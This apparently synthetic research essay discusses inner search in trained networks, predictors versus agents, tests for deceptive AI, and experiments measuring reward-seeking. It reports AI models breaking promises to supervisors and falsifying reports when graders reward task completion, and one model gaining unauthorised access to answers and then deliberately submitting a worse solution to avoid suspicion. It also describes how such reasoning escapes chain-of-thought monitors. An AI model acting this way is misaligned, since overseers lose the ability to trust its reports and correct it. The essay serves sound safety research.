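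Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, also doubts that training produces searches. Human programmers like short programs, and a search is often the shortest program that solves a problem. But when a neural network is trained, the amount of computation is fixed in advance. Vendrov's example is a budget of 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. A network that evaluated ten candidates side by side would have 10 million multiplications per step for each candidate, while a network that maps its input directly to an answer could use all 100 million on that answer. He expects training to find something more like a collection of rules of thumb, or a control system.

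Vendrov makes an exception for problems with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes. Later evidence mostly fits. Sokoban levels have few shortcuts, and a network trained on them learned to compare routes, while Leela seems to rely mainly on recognition. But Leela also shows a limit of the argument, which is that a network can learn to favor the same options as a search without running one. In the comments on his post, Vendrov considers AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind whose network learns to imitate the results of a search. He doubts that this network searches, but thinks it might fail in new situations in ways similar to a search.

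John Wentworth replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that Vendrov's idea of search was too narrow. People planning a trip to the shops start with the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, find a free hour, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be, rather than generating complete plans and scoring them. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as any process that accepts a wide range of goals and returns a plan for each.

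He gives two reasons why such a process could be compact and efficient enough for training to find:

- It can make its own shortcuts. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, and the length of that line is a useful guide to which way to explore. The same guide works for almost any destination.
- It can call on itself. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can go through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A search that accepts any destination can solve both.

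Vendrov said this made him think searches inside trained networks were substantially more likely, although he still rejected the argument from compactness. He also thought the second reason applied only to recurrent networks, not to the transformers in use at the time. That reservation matters less now, because a model that writes out its reasoning can apply the same procedure to one subproblem after another, and looped transformers can repeat their layers within a pass.

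If Wentworth is right, learned planning is both more dangerous and easier to correct. A process that accepts any goal will pursue a bad one as capably as a good one. But its goal is a separate component, so researchers who found it could replace it. They couldn't do this with a network whose preferences are spread over thousands of habits.

### How a predictor can cause harm

A model that only predicts has no objective about the world, but it can still produce harmful output by accurately predicting an agent that has one. If a document appears to come from an AI that deceives its developers, the most probable continuation may be more deception. A program that acts on that prediction will then deceive people.

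Predicting people may also teach a model to plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that forecasting human decisions could require something like human judgement inside the model, including motives for choosing one thing over another, and that the model could reuse this for its own decisions. The observer who planned for the walker needed only a goal of its own to plan for itself.

Forecasts can also bring themselves about. Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail. If the estimate is 20% or less, customers stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it is higher, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would then both be accurate, but publishing the 99% forecast would almost certainly ruin the bank.

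The model doesn't have to plan to end up at the harmful forecast. If its first estimate is 30%, customers panic, and when the developers retrain it on what happened, it learns to predict 99%. A model that chose its forecasts for accuracy, however, would have a reason to prefer the panic. Under the usual logarithmic score, a correct forecast of 5% has an average loss of

−(0.05 × log 0.05 + 0.95 × log 0.95) = 0.20,

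while a correct forecast of 99% has an average loss of only 0.06, because a near-certain event is easier to predict.

Researchers disagree about whether training could produce a predictor that chooses forecasts in this way. Ordinary training uses fixed records, so a forecast can't change the outcome it is scored against, and training never rewards the model for trying. Some argue that a very capable predictor might still pursue accuracy as a goal, since a system with that goal would do equally well on the records and would influence events only later. Others reply that such a system would have to develop gradually, and that early versions would sometimes sacrifice accuracy trying to influence events that had already happened. Training would correct these mistakes and weaken the tendency behind them.

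The reply seems right for training on fixed text, but it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's own words become part of its later input and its reward can depend on what those words lead to. Training then favours outputs for their effects, whether or not the model learns to plan those effects.

### Telling an agent from a predictor of agents

An AI that deceives people and a model that predicts what such an AI would do can produce the same text. AI safety researchers have proposed tests based on how each should respond to new information.

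The simplest test is to give a model a prompt full of examples of its own bad behaviour. A well-behaved agent should still behave well, since its past mistakes don't change its goals, whereas a predictor should infer that the text is about a badly behaved AI and continue it that way. Suppose the predictor starts with a 1% probability that the AI is bad, and that bad AIs misbehave in 90% of cases and good ones in 5%. Each example of misbehaviour multiplies the odds that the AI is bad by 18, so the probability rises to 15% after one example, 77% after two and 98% after three. After three examples, the predictor should put the probability of misbehaviour in the next case at about 89%.

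Another test gives the model reliable information about what AIs like it tend to do. If a predictor of deceptive AIs learned that most deceptive AIs trained in similar ways have a certain goal, it should start to imitate that goal, while a deceptive agent would keep its own. Nobody can easily measure the goal of a deceptive model, so a practical version would use information about what most helpful AIs do. This information should affect a predictor more than an agent, but an agent should also respond to it, because the behaviour of other helpful AIs is evidence about what is helpful. The test can therefore rank models against each other but can't classify a single model in isolation. It also fails if the model doesn't believe the information.

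Another test uses a trap, a situation in which a deceptive AI might think nobody is watching. Suppose 1% of deceptive AIs would fall for it. A single deceptive agent is probably among the other 99% and would never reveal itself. A predictor samples from the whole range of deceptive AIs, so it should misbehave in about 1% of its samples. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 samples would be about 1 in 23,000.

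These tests work better on a model trained only on text than on one also trained with reinforcement learning. In the first test, further training might only make a predictor more confident that it is writing as a good AI. If the starting probability of a bad AI were one in a million, it would take five bad examples instead of two to push that probability above 50%, so a longer prompt would still show that the model is a predictor. But reinforcement learning can also directly reward good answers that follow bad ones. A model that had learned to respond this way would pass as an agent without having any goals. A real agent could also fail the test if it wanted to do what the user asked and took the bad examples as instructions.

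Capable models may also recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues show examples in which a model reads a prompt about a conflict between its grader and its users and decides that the prompt is a trap. In one example, the model sides with users because it thinks graders will reward that, so its answer would be misleading evidence that it serves users.

### Measuring whom a model tries to please

Højmark and colleagues got around this problem by changing what models believe without putting anything in the prompt. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

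They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour of an AI it has read about. If R is the share of programs that use the style, the measure is

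logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, grader doesn't),

where the logit is the log-odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents had to contrast the wishes of two parties. In earlier attempts, they described only one party, and models inferred everyone else's wishes from it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership would want it too. The contrasting documents worked better. When the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please its grader, its users or OpenAI's leadership, the method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

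They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against every other party. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to the documents in general.

In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

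| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so it didn't learn to lie from the documents. Their effect shows that its honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would be graded. A similar gap appeared when the model could falsify a report.

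This is close to the test that distinguished the planner in the maze from the observer who planned for someone else. When the researchers changed the evidence about what the grader wanted, the model's choices changed too, so it was at least partly using the grader's standard. But the result doesn't show that the model compares actions by their consequences, because it could have learned to recognise what a grader likes and produce it directly.

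The result also leaves open why the model pleases the grader. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another goal, which would be deceptive alignment. Researchers could try to separate these with the same method, using one set of documents that says grades change the model's weights and another that says developers only record them. A model that values approval should behave the same in both cases, but one protecting another goal has less reason to please a grader that can't change its weights.

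vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't refute the original finding, but it is a reason not to assume that the finding applies to every model trained this way.

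### Why reward-seeking might spread

A trait can become more common in training even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In the equation's basic form, selection changes the average level of a trait by the covariance between the trait and relative success. Suppose that half of a model's answers include reasoning about what the grader wants, and that these succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training made answers more common in proportion to their success, the share with this reasoning would rise from 50% to 60%, then to 69%. It would rise just as fast if the reasoning did not help and merely tended to accompany good answers.

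The first experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking* used a simple policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on the action's quality, not on any trait. Traits correlated with high quality still spread, and those correlated with poor quality declined.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can find and address the causes of misaligned traits. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that variety in the training tasks is one such pressure. A rule that helps in only one of 100 environments gets reinforced in 1% of training, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, can help in all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start,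 if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires the variety to increase by roughly a constant factor.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour search. Varied tasks might similarly favour a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward, but that is inference and needn't involve search. A model could do it very well and then produce the answer by habit, so varied training might lead to reward-seeking long before it leads to planning.

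### What monitors can read

Some models write out their reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This written reasoning looks like planning, because the model chose its answer based on how people might react. Deceptive alignment would also require the model to be protecting an objective from being changed by training, which this case doesn't show.

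Reading a model's written reasoning already misses some cases, though. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader.

Højmark and colleagues summarise other findings from Anthropic that support the same conclusion. A monitor that reads activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers steered the model against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation.

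These are signs that a model's inferences about a grader affect its behaviour. Planning within a single pass would be harder to monitor, because the model could weigh its options and write down only the result. The limited number of layers does little to prevent this, since the choice in the grid example involves two options and one consequence of each, far less than the several dependent steps that GPT-6 Astra can already complete without writing anything. The harder requirement is a lasting objective for the model to protect, and none of these studies has found one.

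A monitor for such planning would also have to find the option the model rejected and the predicted consequence that led the model to reject it. Detecting a thought about the grader would not be enough, because any model that predicts grades well may have one. Researchers would have to show that changing the predicted consequence changes the choice. Nobody has yet done this even for the last word of a rhyming couplet, where researchers know the options and roughly where to look for them.
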